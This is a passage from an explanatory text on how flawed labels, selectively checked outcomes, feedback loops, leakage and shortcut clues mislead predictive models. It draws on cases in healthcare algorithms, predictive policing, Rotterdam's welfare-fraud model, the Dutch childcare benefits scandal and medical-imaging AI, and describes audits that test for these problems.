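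The study's most quoted figure, a rise in the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers compared a White patient just above the 97th percentile with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the threshold were equally ill.

Changing the label produced a different result. The researchers trained new models on two thirds of the data, again without race, and tested them on the rest. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The model that predicted chronic conditions was worse at identifying high-cost patients, as its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model that predicted cost.

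| How patients reach the selected group | Black share |
|---|---|
| Original score, top 3% | 17.7% |
| Simulated swaps until patients at the threshold are equally ill | 46.5% |
| New model trained on cost, top 3% | 14.1% |
| New model trained on chronic conditions, top 3% | 26.7% |
| Patients who actually enrolled, 1.3% of the sample | 19.2% |
| Worst predicted health, same number of places | 29.2% |

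Doctors helped decide who enrolled, so they could have corrected the ranking. The enrolled group was 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors undid a small part of the bias, but the difference was not statistically significant in the test they report (*P* = 0.83).

There is a case for using cost as the label, since the programme aims partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. But care management works mainly by preventing sudden crises, and it increases some kinds of spending, so the cost of avoidable emergencies would fit its purpose better than total cost. The number of chronic conditions is also only a proxy, because the sickest patients may not be the ones an extra nurse would help most. The study measured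 which patients the algorithm selected, but did not estimate how much harm this did to the health of patients it passed over.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. They then worked together to test a label that combined health with cost. Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score, and the new label reduced this gap by 84%. The test used stored data and does not show which label the manufacturer's customers later used.

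A flawed label also changes which inputs a model should have. The earlier advice to give a forecasting model every available feature assumed that the label was the outcome people cared about. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that an extra feature can improve predictions of the proxy while making predictions of the real quantity worse. This happens if, with the other features held fixed, the extra feature is positively correlated with one and negatively correlated with the other. For example, a model might predict arrest as a proxy for offending. Heavy patrols in a district raise its residents' chance of arrest, even if they offend slightly less than similar people elsewhere. Adding district as a feature would then raise these residents' scores when their scores should be lower.

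### Outcomes known only for people someone chose to check

Some labels, which researchers call *selective labels*, exist only because an official, a doctor or a police officer decided to look. For example, nobody knows whether a welfare recipient broke the rules until someone investigates, and investigators do not choose people at random. The pneumonia data from Pittsburgh had a similar gap because they contained no patients whom doctors had treated at home.

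A model trained on such records learns P(*Y* | *X*, checked), the chance of a violation among people with features *X* who were checked, but the user wants P(*Y* | *X*), the chance among everyone with those features. The two are equal only if, among people with the same *X*, who was checked was unrelated to who had broken the rules.

Suppose that 20% of men and 20% of women on benefits have broken a rule. Officials investigate 100 men picked at random and find 20 violations. They investigate 100 women because of tips from neighbours, which are often right, and find 50. A model trained on these 200 cases will rate women as two and a half times as risky as men, and that rating will look correct on a random test split of the same cases.

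The remedy is to check some people at random and keep their results separate. If about a fifth of people have broken a rule, 400 random checks will give the overall rate to within about 4 percentage points. Comparing groups requires more checks. Random checks mostly burden people who have done nothing wrong, but without them the user has no independent measure to compare with the score.

### When scores decide where people look next

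Selective labels do more damage when a model's scores direct the next round of checks, and the results then become new training data. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated this for predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to tell police where to patrol. They worked in these steps:

1. They took the Oakland police department's records of drug crimes for 2010.
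2. For an independent measure, they combined a national survey of drug use with data on the city's population to estimate where drug users lived. The estimates spread across the city, while the police records clustered in a few mostly non-white, poorer districts.
3. They ran a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product, on the police records to choose areas to patrol in 2011.
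4. They compared the residents of those areas. The software would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.
5. They assumed that extra patrols would raise recorded crime in the targeted areas by 20%, and fed the new records back in. The algorithm's forecasts for those areas rose further.

A hypothetical example shows why further policing does not correct the records. Two districts have equal amounts of crime, but last year police sent 60 patrols to district A and 40 to district B, and each patrol recorded one offence. If police divide patrols each year in proportion to recorded crime, A will keep getting 60, and the records will never show that the districts have equal crime. If police instead send 80 of the 100 patrols to the district with more recorded crime, next year's records will show four times as much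 crime in A as in B. In both cases, the forecast that A will have more recorded crime will be correct.

In *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, Isaac told Mic that police were basically using crime-prediction software to validate their own decisions. The software had pointed to districts where Oakland's officers already went, so its agreement with the officers was no evidence that either was right.

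The simulation did not direct any real policing in Oakland, and its 20% increase was an assumption, so it shows how a loop could work but does not measure a real one. Drug use is also not the same as drug crime, since street dealers are easier to find than people who take drugs at home. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from HRDAG, the human-rights research group where Lum worked, addresses the objection that PredPol learns from crime reports and not from arrests. The Oakland data were also crime reports. The distinction makes little difference for drug offences, because a report usually exists only when an officer has found something. It matters more for burglary, because victims call the police wherever the patrols are, so the loop should be weaker.

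*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, reports a field experiment in Los Angeles. On some days officers patrolled areas chosen by an algorithm, and on others they patrolled areas chosen by human analysts. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. For judging whether the software adds bias to existing practice, this is better evidence than a simulation. It cannot show that the existing practice was fair, because the analysts also worked from police records.

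### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture, to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) and the magazine WIRED obtained the model, its code and its training data, and published their examination of the model in March 2023.

The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, language, neighbourhood and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city ranked everyone by score and referred the top tenth for investigation, about 1,000 people in an average year. Lighthouse Reports explains that the label was "yes fraud" or "no fraud", but that "yes" also covered unintentional violations, so someone who had misunderstood a form got the same label as someone who had hidden an income. An official who read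 a high score as a sign of dishonesty was therefore inferring intent, which the label did not record.

The labels also came from an unrepresentative group of people. The city trained the model on 12,707 past investigations, according to PS News (2023). Some began with random selection, others with anonymous tips or campaigns against particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in the city's random sample. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, while a representative dataset would have had about 880. Even so, age influenced the score more than any other input.

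The city retrained the model every year on data that included the cases the model had selected. Lum and Isaac simulated this same feedback loop, but nobody has measured how much it changed the scores in the city's system.

In its own evaluation, Rotterdam found that the model was 50% better than random selection at finding violations. If that held among all recipients, about 32% of those it selected had broken a rule, and the other two thirds were investigated even though they hadn't. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for Lighthouse, called it "essentially random guessing".

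To find out what raised the scores, Lighthouse copied the training data and changed only one characteristic for everyone. People were 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group when their Dutch was set to poor as when it was set to good. When Lighthouse changed several characteristics at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be in that group as a single Dutch man. These tests show which characteristics affected the model's scores, but they can't show whether it overestimated the risk for any group, because the city withheld the labels. Some of the altered records also combined characteristics that are unlikely to occur together.

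The model selected whom the city investigated, and so exposed some people, such as those with poor Dutch, to more investigations. Officials and rules determined how those people were treated. Investigators searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes during home visits, and small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the complete loss of benefits. If the city had selected people at random, others would have faced the same treatment.

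Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. By then, government-backed auditors had found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results, according to a WIRED story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city told Lighthouse that it had changed the inputs four times and reached similar conclusions in its own tests. The model's code had included a check for over-represented groups, but the city never used it. Amsterdam later spent years trying to build a fraud model without such bias.

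### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The model's share of the harm is harder to establish in the Netherlands' best-known benefits scandal. For years the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their childcare benefits and demanded the money back. The debts contributed to divorces, and some parents lost custody of their children. The practice became public in 2018.

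To help choose which parents to investigate, the authority used a machine-learning model that classified applications by risk. The Dutch data protection authority criticised the model's use of whether a parent was a Dutch national. Nationality does not make a claim wrong, but if officials had looked harder at foreign parents in the past, they would have found more errors among them, and a model trained on those findings would have treated nationality as a sign of risk. Lighthouse Reports notes that the extent of the model's role remains unclear.

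The model could expose a parent to scrutiny, even unfairly, but it did not set the size of the debt. Officials reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a missing receipt or a small unpaid contribution, and the courts allowed this for years. Under these rules, a parent could face ruin even if officials had picked them without any model. If the rules had been milder, a parent flagged by the model would only have had to correct a form.

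A ruling of 25 November 2026 by a court in The Hague also concerns what officials did after selection. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that the court held the state liable to the children of one affected mother. Over eight years, the tax authority had reclaimed large sums from her and deducted them from her other benefits, including housing and health care. The court found that the resulting hardship was foreseeable and that the state had not given enough weight to the children's interests. It stressed that the case was exceptional and does not make the state liable to every affected child. It has yet to decide the damages.

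The compensation budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*, and the minister in charge hopes to finish by the end of 2027. The government first estimated that there were several thousand victims, but by June 2026, 44,000 people had received compensation.

"Compensated" is also a label that officials recorded for their own reasons, so 44,000 is not a reliable count of the people the scandal harmed, let alone of those harmed by an algorithm. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say that at least 20,000 of these people were not victims. The government had counted parents as victims if the tax authority stopped their benefits without first sending a letter that gave them a chance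 to respond. Officials assumed that the records of those letters were incomplete, so they believed parents who said no letter had come. Earlier in 2026, the government's audit service examined the records and found no reason to doubt their accuracy. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's figure, but said nobody could establish the true number without reassessing every file.

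## Finding clues in the data that give the answer away

Even when a label records the right thing, a model can predict it from the wrong clues. An X-ray of a collapsed lung, for example, often shows the tube a doctor has inserted to treat it, so a model can detect the collapse from the tube rather than from the lung itself. Before trusting a model, users need to search its inputs for clues like this. Most come from the place or equipment that produced the data, treatment already given, leakage between training and test data, or differences in how developers collected data for the groups they compare.

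Users can't assume that developers have already checked for shortcuts. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues conclude in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

A simple check is to remove the relevant evidence from the data and train the model again. If it still does well, something else in the data is giving the answer away. *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* describes models that classified tumours accurately from images containing no information about the tumour. The models probably picked up clues from which slice of each scan radiologists had chosen to include.

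The result of this check can be ambiguous if the developer removes only some of the evidence. In *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell 990 brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from 990 scans of healthy people. After software had cut away the skull, the networks were right 81.6% of the time. Reducing those scans to pure black and white, which destroyed the contrast between grey and white matter, left accuracy at 78% to 82%, so the networks hardly needed the brain's internal texture. But the black-and-white scans still showed brain shrinkage, a real sign of Alzheimer's, as well as any outline the skull-removing software had left, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the accuracy.

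### Marks of place and equipment

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The pneumonia label was positive for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

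A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two places combined, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. As in the earlier calculation with two invented hospitals, a rule that ignored the images and scored patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate did well on the combined set, with an AUROC of 0.861. In Indiana, which had supplied no training images, the network's AUROC was 0.815.

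A gap between combined and separate scores should raise suspicion, but it does not prove that a network has learned to use the hospital as a clue. Another network in the study was trained only on Mount Sinai images, so it could not have learned that the two hospitals had different pneumonia rates. Yet it also did better on the combined images (0.862) than on those from Mount Sinai (0.802) or the NIH (0.717).

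To test this, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, with 10,000 from each hospital. They kept the pneumonia rate at exactly 5% in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They then trained a network on each set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
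| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

In the most unequal sets, predicting from the hospital alone would give an AUROC of about 0.76. As this clue became more useful, the networks scored higher at the hospitals they were trained on but lower in Indiana. When the two rates were equal, there was almost no gap between these scores.

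Hiding the obvious marks would not have solved the problem. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner to show left and right, but on average 73% of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanner settings, image processing or file compression may all have contributed.

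The risk remains even when all the data comes from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand afterwards.

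The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. Some of the difference in pneumonia rates also came from the labels, since the software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Combining hospitals may well have helped, because the network trained on two hospitals scored higher in Indiana than the networks trained on one, which scored 0.725 and 0.756, but the uncertainty is too large to be sure. It would still be a mistake to quote 0.931 to a hospital in Indiana as the score to expect there.

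### Traces of treatment already given

Pneumothorax is a lung collapse caused by air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain. In *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues examined a network that detected pneumothorax in the NIH's public X-rays. A radiologist marked which images showed a drain. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Patients without a drain most need the diagnosis, because nobody has treated them yet.

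Testing such a model at another hospital might not reveal the fault, because hospitals everywhere use chest drains. Zech and colleagues warn that models relying on common medical practice may generalise well but still be of little use to doctors. The user has to ask when in a patient's care each input was created, and whether it would exist when the model gives its answer.

Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis model with the same problem. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics early. The model came from Epic, a leading supplier of electronic health records, and used the data in each inpatient's record to calculate a sepsis score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but there was little independent evidence because the model was proprietary.

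In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only about one in eight flagged patients developed sepsis. The alert identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given timely antibiotics.

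Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model, as a hospital needs to do before using it. That is a fair objection to the figures for alerts and missed cases, since a hospital can change the threshold to get fewer alerts but more missed cases, or the reverse. The objection doesn't apply to the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC covers every possible threshold. Raising that figure would require changing the model itself, for example by retraining it on local data.

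A doctor who suspects sepsis will order a blood culture, measure lactate, and start fluids or antibiotics. These actions appear in the record, so a model can raise a patient's risk score because a doctor already suspects sepsis. A later study from the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), analysed 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.62 for all predictions made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers also excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to act.

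Some of that fall may occur because there are fewer signs of any kind early in an illness, which makes earlier predictions harder even for a model that ignores what doctors do. The study covered only one university's patients. But an alert is supposed to point out something clinicians haven't noticed, and the model could not do that for these patients.

Epic had already begun to revise the model. In October 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that the company was adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relying less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Epic also advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients before using it. The Michigan results do not apply to that version. A good result at one hospital would also reveal little about another that had trained the model on different data, so each hospital needs its own test, restricted to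 predictions made before treatment began.

### Leakage between training and test data

*Leakage* occurs when the training or test data contain information that would not be available when the model is used. The sepsis model's use of doctors' orders was close to this, although the orders were in the record when it calculated its later scores. In the simplest form of leakage, a developer tests a model on cases that were effectively in its training data. Suppose a fifth of the test images have copies in the training data, and the model gets all of these right but only 70% of the others. The developer will report an accuracy of 76% instead of 70%.

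In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan compiled other researchers' reports of leakage, which covered 17 fields and 294 affected papers. This count depends on where researchers chose to look, so it is not an estimate of how common leakage is.

They divide leakage into eight types, which fall under three headings:

- The developer fails to separate training and test data. There may be no test set at all, or duplicates may appear in both sets. The developer may also use the test data when filling in missing values or choosing features.
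- The model uses an input it should not have. One study of high blood pressure included whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure.
- The test data do not represent the cases the user cares about. Some may come from before the training data when the aim is to predict the future, or from the same people as the training data.

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars, where the several papers claiming that complex machine-learning models were far better than logistic regression all had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which passed information about the outcomes between the two. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

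Different images of the same person can cause leakage because a network may recognise the patient's anatomy. Zech and colleagues therefore kept all of a patient's Mount Sinai or NIH images in the same set. Tinauer and colleagues did the same with their 1,980 brain scans, which came from 360 people.

Searching for copies is easy to get wrong. *From benchmark to user*, an audit of a prototype for oral health screening, recommends checking both the validation and test data for exact, mirrored and rotated copies, and reporting the number found as a minimum. The auditors' first attempt had several errors, including a programming error that made their software skip the check for mirrored images.

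Leakage can also be built into the label. *Label leakage unmasked* examines autism screening datasets in which a fixed rule produces the label from questionnaire answers. A model that receives those answers can reproduce the rule. For the toddlers in the data, the answers determined the label exactly. A near-perfect score on such data shows only that the model has learned to add up the answers. It is not evidence that the model can detect autism, because the label was a screening result and not a diagnosis.

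### Groups collected in different ways

In early 2020, researchers hurried to build models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Few hospitals had released images of the disease, so many teams took positive cases from one collection and negative cases from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the label, even if it had nothing to do with the lungs.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined what such models learn in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). In one of their datasets, the positive images came from an online repository that had gathered them from many sources, and the negative ones came from the NIH. Their networks had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources, but only between 0.7 and 0.8 on X-rays from other hospitals. Attribution maps, which estimate which parts of an image influenced the output,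 highlighted features outside the lungs, such as the markers that show left and right.

Even when both groups came from Spanish collections from the same region, the networks did much worse on images from elsewhere. Matching the groups on a few known characteristics therefore offers limited protection, because the developer can't match them on a difference nobody has noticed.

In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which removed most of the lungs and therefore most of the evidence of COVID-19. They obtained results similar to those from complete images. When a developer combines two collections in this way, users should ask for this test first, since it takes little more work than training the original model.

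The safest design is to collect data from people with and without the disease together, at the same places and with the same equipment, before anyone knows who has it. If that is impossible, the developer should at least include positive and negative cases from every source, because a source that supplies only one kind reveals the label of every case it supplies.

### Clues announced as discoveries

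When a network predicts something that no expert can see, people may conclude that it has found a new sign. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Hill, Koback and Schilling tested how easily this can mislead. They trained simple networks to predict whether a person avoided refried beans or beer, using more than 25,000 knee X-rays from an American arthritis study that had also asked people about their diet. The networks achieved an AUROC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

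Knees show no plausible sign of either habit, but the networks could detect other facts from the images, including the person's sex and race, the clinic and the maker of the X-ray machine. People who differ in these ways tend to eat and drink differently. When the researchers tried to stop the networks from using one clue, the networks started using another they had not used before. Removing a single clue is therefore poor evidence that a network's remaining clues are genuine.

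*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that the networks also produced spurious attribution maps. A researcher who started with a more believable idea, such as a link between diet and bone density, might have published a result like this as a discovery.

In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (2016), Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang reported that a network could tell criminals from other people with just under 90% accuracy. They used 1,856 ID-style photographs of Chinese men. Police sources supplied the 730 photographs of men labelled as criminals, and the researchers took the other 1,126 from the internet. They also reported that the two groups differed in facial measurements such as the curvature of the upper lip.

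The researchers checked their result by shuffling the labels at random and training the network again. Accuracy fell to about chance, which suggested that the network had not merely memorised the faces. But shuffling the labels also breaks the link between the label and the source of the photograph, so accuracy would fall whether the network had used criminality or the source.

Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov offered a simpler explanation in their 2017 essay *Physiognomy's New Clothes*. In the examples Wu and Zhang printed, the men labelled non-criminal seemed to be smiling slightly and the others frowning. A smile changes the curve of the lip. Men who choose a photograph for a website are more likely to look pleasant than men in a police file.

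Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese colleagues saw somewhat more relaxed faces, not smiles. This does little to support their claim, because how relaxed a man looks may also depend on who took the photograph and why. To tell whether the difference came from the men or from the photographs, they would have needed pictures of both groups taken by the same office for the same purpose, before any of the men were accused.

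Even well-matched photographs would not have shown that faces reveal a tendency to commit crimes. The label recorded whom police and courts had treated as criminals, and people also judge others by their faces. If witnesses or judges are quicker to believe that a man with a certain look is guilty, a model can learn their prejudice from those photographs.

### Auditing a dataset before training

Zech and colleagues found the reversed scanner images by chance. A tool called G-AUDIT searches more systematically, examining a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. Its developers work at the US Food and Drug Administration and at Johns Hopkins University. *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (ICT Health, 2026) reports that *npj Digital Medicine* published the method in July 2026. G-AUDIT extends the method in *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), which found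 nearly invisible artificial marks in medical images.

As Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe it, the tool measures two things for every recorded attribute *A*, such as the clinic, the year or the patient's age. *Utility* is how much the attribute reveals about the label *Y*:

utility = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label, measured in bits, and H(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the earlier example of two invented hospitals, knowing the hospital reduces the uncertainty about who is sick from 0.77 bits to 0.63, so the hospital attribute's utility is 0.14 bits before the tool adjusts for chance.

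*Detectability* is how well a model can predict the attribute from the input alone. To measure it, the auditor trains a separate network to predict, for example, the clinic from each image, and tests it on images it has not seen. If the disease affects the image and one clinic has more sick patients, the network could guess the clinic from signs of the disease, and the clinic would seem detectable even if it left no mark on the images. The auditor avoids this by training one network on sick patients and another on healthy ones.

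An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores highly on both measures. Drenkow and colleagues audited a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images labeled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
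| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The size of an image has no medical meaning, but it can indicate which camera or clinic produced it. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, but networks could still predict the original size. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but had no utility for predicting the label in this dataset, so a model could not use it as a shortcut. A model could still work better on some skin colours than on others.

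The utilities look small, and the paper gives no threshold for a dangerous score. To show what the scores mean in practice, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, varied how closely it matched the label, and trained models on these images. They then tested the models on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. At the level of utility found for the real attributes, AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly the worst case, since a real clue is usually harder to read than an artificial mark and its link to the label rarely reverses completely.

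The researchers also audited 34,386 intensive care records used to predict which patients would die. The most detectable attributes included the use of a ventilator, drugs that raise blood pressure, and whether a temperature reading was missing. Several of these reflect treatment or a doctor's decision about what to measure. A third dataset contained doctors' notes labelled for stigmatising language. In two of the three tasks, the medical specialty revealed more about the label than the patient's race or sex did.

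A high score does not show that an attribute is spurious, because real evidence of disease also scores highly on both measures. Someone who knows the field therefore has to judge each result. A ventilator, for instance, is a poor clue for deciding who needs urgent attention, but it may be a sensible input for an insurer forecasting deaths.

The tool can also miss clues because it tests only attributes that somebody has recorded. ICT Health gives the example of a clinic that often puts rulers in its photographs to track the growth of lesions. The audit of the skin images did not include rulers as an attribute, so it could detect them only through a recorded attribute that tends to occur with them, such as the camera. The auditor still needs to look at a sample of images from each group and ask the staff who took them how they did it.

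### A readable clue may go unused

An audit can show that the data contain a clue, but a model trained on the data may not rely on it. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, ran an experiment to distinguish whether a clue was available from whether a model used it. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the sound waves the tissue gives off. The researchers had images from 295 people, some healthy and some with peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries of the legs. The images came from two devices of the same model.

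The researchers first corrected the images for the devices' known faults, such as broken sensors. A network could still identify the device that made an image, with an AUROC of 1.0. The AUROC was 0.98 even for a patch of tissue three millimetres square when the network had all the wavelengths. Diagnosing the disease was much harder, with an AUROC of about 0.77.

They then chose training sets with different correlations between the device and the disease. They measured the correlation with the coefficient φ, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when the device predicts the disease perfectly. If the sick and healthy groups are the same size and each device made half the images, a φ of 0.5 means one device made 75% of the images of sick people and 25% of the images of healthy people.

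When device and diagnosis were uncorrelated in the training data (φ = 0), the diagnostic networks performed about equally well on both devices, and changing the correlation in the test data made little difference. Networks trained with a correlation of −0.5 did well on test data with the same correlation, but their AUROC fell steadily as that correlation weakened and then reversed. They tended to label people sick if the image came from one device and healthy if it came from the other. Some bias was already present at a correlation strength of 0.25, and at the maximum strength the networks relied on the device alone.

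The device was equally easy to identify in every case, so ease of identification could not explain the difference. The networks began to rely on the device when it helped them predict the label. Zech and colleagues had found the same with hospitals. Their networks could have identified which hospital an X-ray came from in all five sets of patients, but they performed almost equally well on X-rays from the training hospitals and from Indiana when both training hospitals had the same pneumonia rate.

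The two devices were slightly different versions, so identical ones might be harder to tell apart. How much a network relies on such a clue also depends on the task. Bender and colleagues suggest that their networks relied on the device so readily because it was far easier to recognise than the disease, and that a stronger correlation might do less harm where the disease is easier to see.

Finding the clue inside a trained model does not prove that the model uses it. In the networks trained with φ at 0, the early layers still carried more information about the device than about the disease. This imbalance faded in the deeper layers and did not appear to affect the diagnoses much. But if another team reused those early layers for a new task, on data where the device happened to predict the answer, the new model could use the device information.

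## Testing the model where the suspected clue stops working

Bender and colleagues could tell whether their networks relied on the imaging device because they had test images in which the device no longer predicted the disease. The same idea works on a finished model. If its accuracy holds up where a clue has stopped giving the answer away, the model does not depend on that clue. A tester can apply this in four ways, roughly in order of cost:

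1. Compare the model with a simple baseline, such as a rule that uses only the suspected clue.
2. Run a *stratified test*, which measures performance separately within groups of cases that share the clue.
3. Test the model at a site where the clue and the outcome have a weaker or reversed association.
4. Change the clue in individual cases and leave everything else alone.

Dawood, Branson and colleagues applied most of these tests to models that read cancer slides (*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, 2026).

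### Two cancer markers that occur together

Pathologists examine a tumour by looking at a thin, stained slice of it under a microscope. The choice of treatment often also depends on *biomarkers*, such as a mutation in a particular gene, and detecting these usually requires a separate molecular test. Developers have trained networks to predict biomarkers from the stained slice alone, which would be quicker and cheaper. Dawood and colleagues studied such networks using data on 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer (cancer of the lining of the womb).

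Many biomarkers occur together, so a network can predict one by detecting another. In colorectal cancer, a mutation in the gene BRAF often accompanies microsatellite instability (MSI). Microsatellites are short, repetitive stretches of DNA that cells easily miscopy. Healthy cells repair these errors, but in a tumour with MSI this repair fails and the errors accumulate. BRAF helps control cell growth, and its best-known cancer mutation, V600E, keeps the growth signal constantly on.

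The BRAF mutation and MSI often share an origin. The mutation tends to arise early in a kind of polyp whose DNA collects methyl groups, chemical tags that can silence genes. If the tags silence MLH1, one of the repair genes, the tumour develops MSI as well. But each can occur without the other. People who inherit a faulty repair gene get tumours with MSI that rarely have the BRAF mutation, and some tumours with the mutation have a working repair system.

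Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, which contains the study's reviews and the researchers' replies, explains why the difference matters for treatment. Tumours with MSI often respond to drugs such as pembrolizumab, which help the immune system attack the cancer. For tumours with the BRAF mutation, doctors use drugs that block the growth signal. A model that mixes up the two could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment, even if its overall AUROC is high.

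Suppose that 150 of 1,000 patients with colorectal cancer have MSI. The BRAF mutation occurs in 75 of those 150 and in 50 of the other 850. A developer trains a model to predict MSI, but the model learns to recognise only the visible effects of the BRAF mutation. Its AUROC for MSI is 0.72, which looks respectable, but 50 of the 125 patients it flags do not have MSI, and it misses 75 who do.

### Comparing the model with a simple baseline

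A baseline shows how much of a model's score someone could get without the model. For cancer slides, an obvious baseline is tumour grade, the rating pathologists already give for how abnormal a tumour looks. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the networks were just over 80% accurate for certain biomarkers, compared with about 75% for grade alone. A hospital that bought such a network would gain about five percentage points of accuracy over using the grade it already had.

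A small gap between the network's score and the baseline's does not prove that the network relies on grade, because different evidence can lead to similar scores. To find out whether the network adds anything to grade, the tester can fit one simple model to grade alone and another to grade plus the network's output, then compare them on new patients. Even if the gap is large, the network may be using a spurious clue that the baseline left out.

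The baseline should include any clue the tester suspects, even one with no medical meaning. *ShortKit-ML* notes that the type of scanner can strongly predict which hip X-rays carry the label "fracture". A network that detects hip fractures should therefore at least beat a rule that knows only the scanner. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) found that this concern is real.

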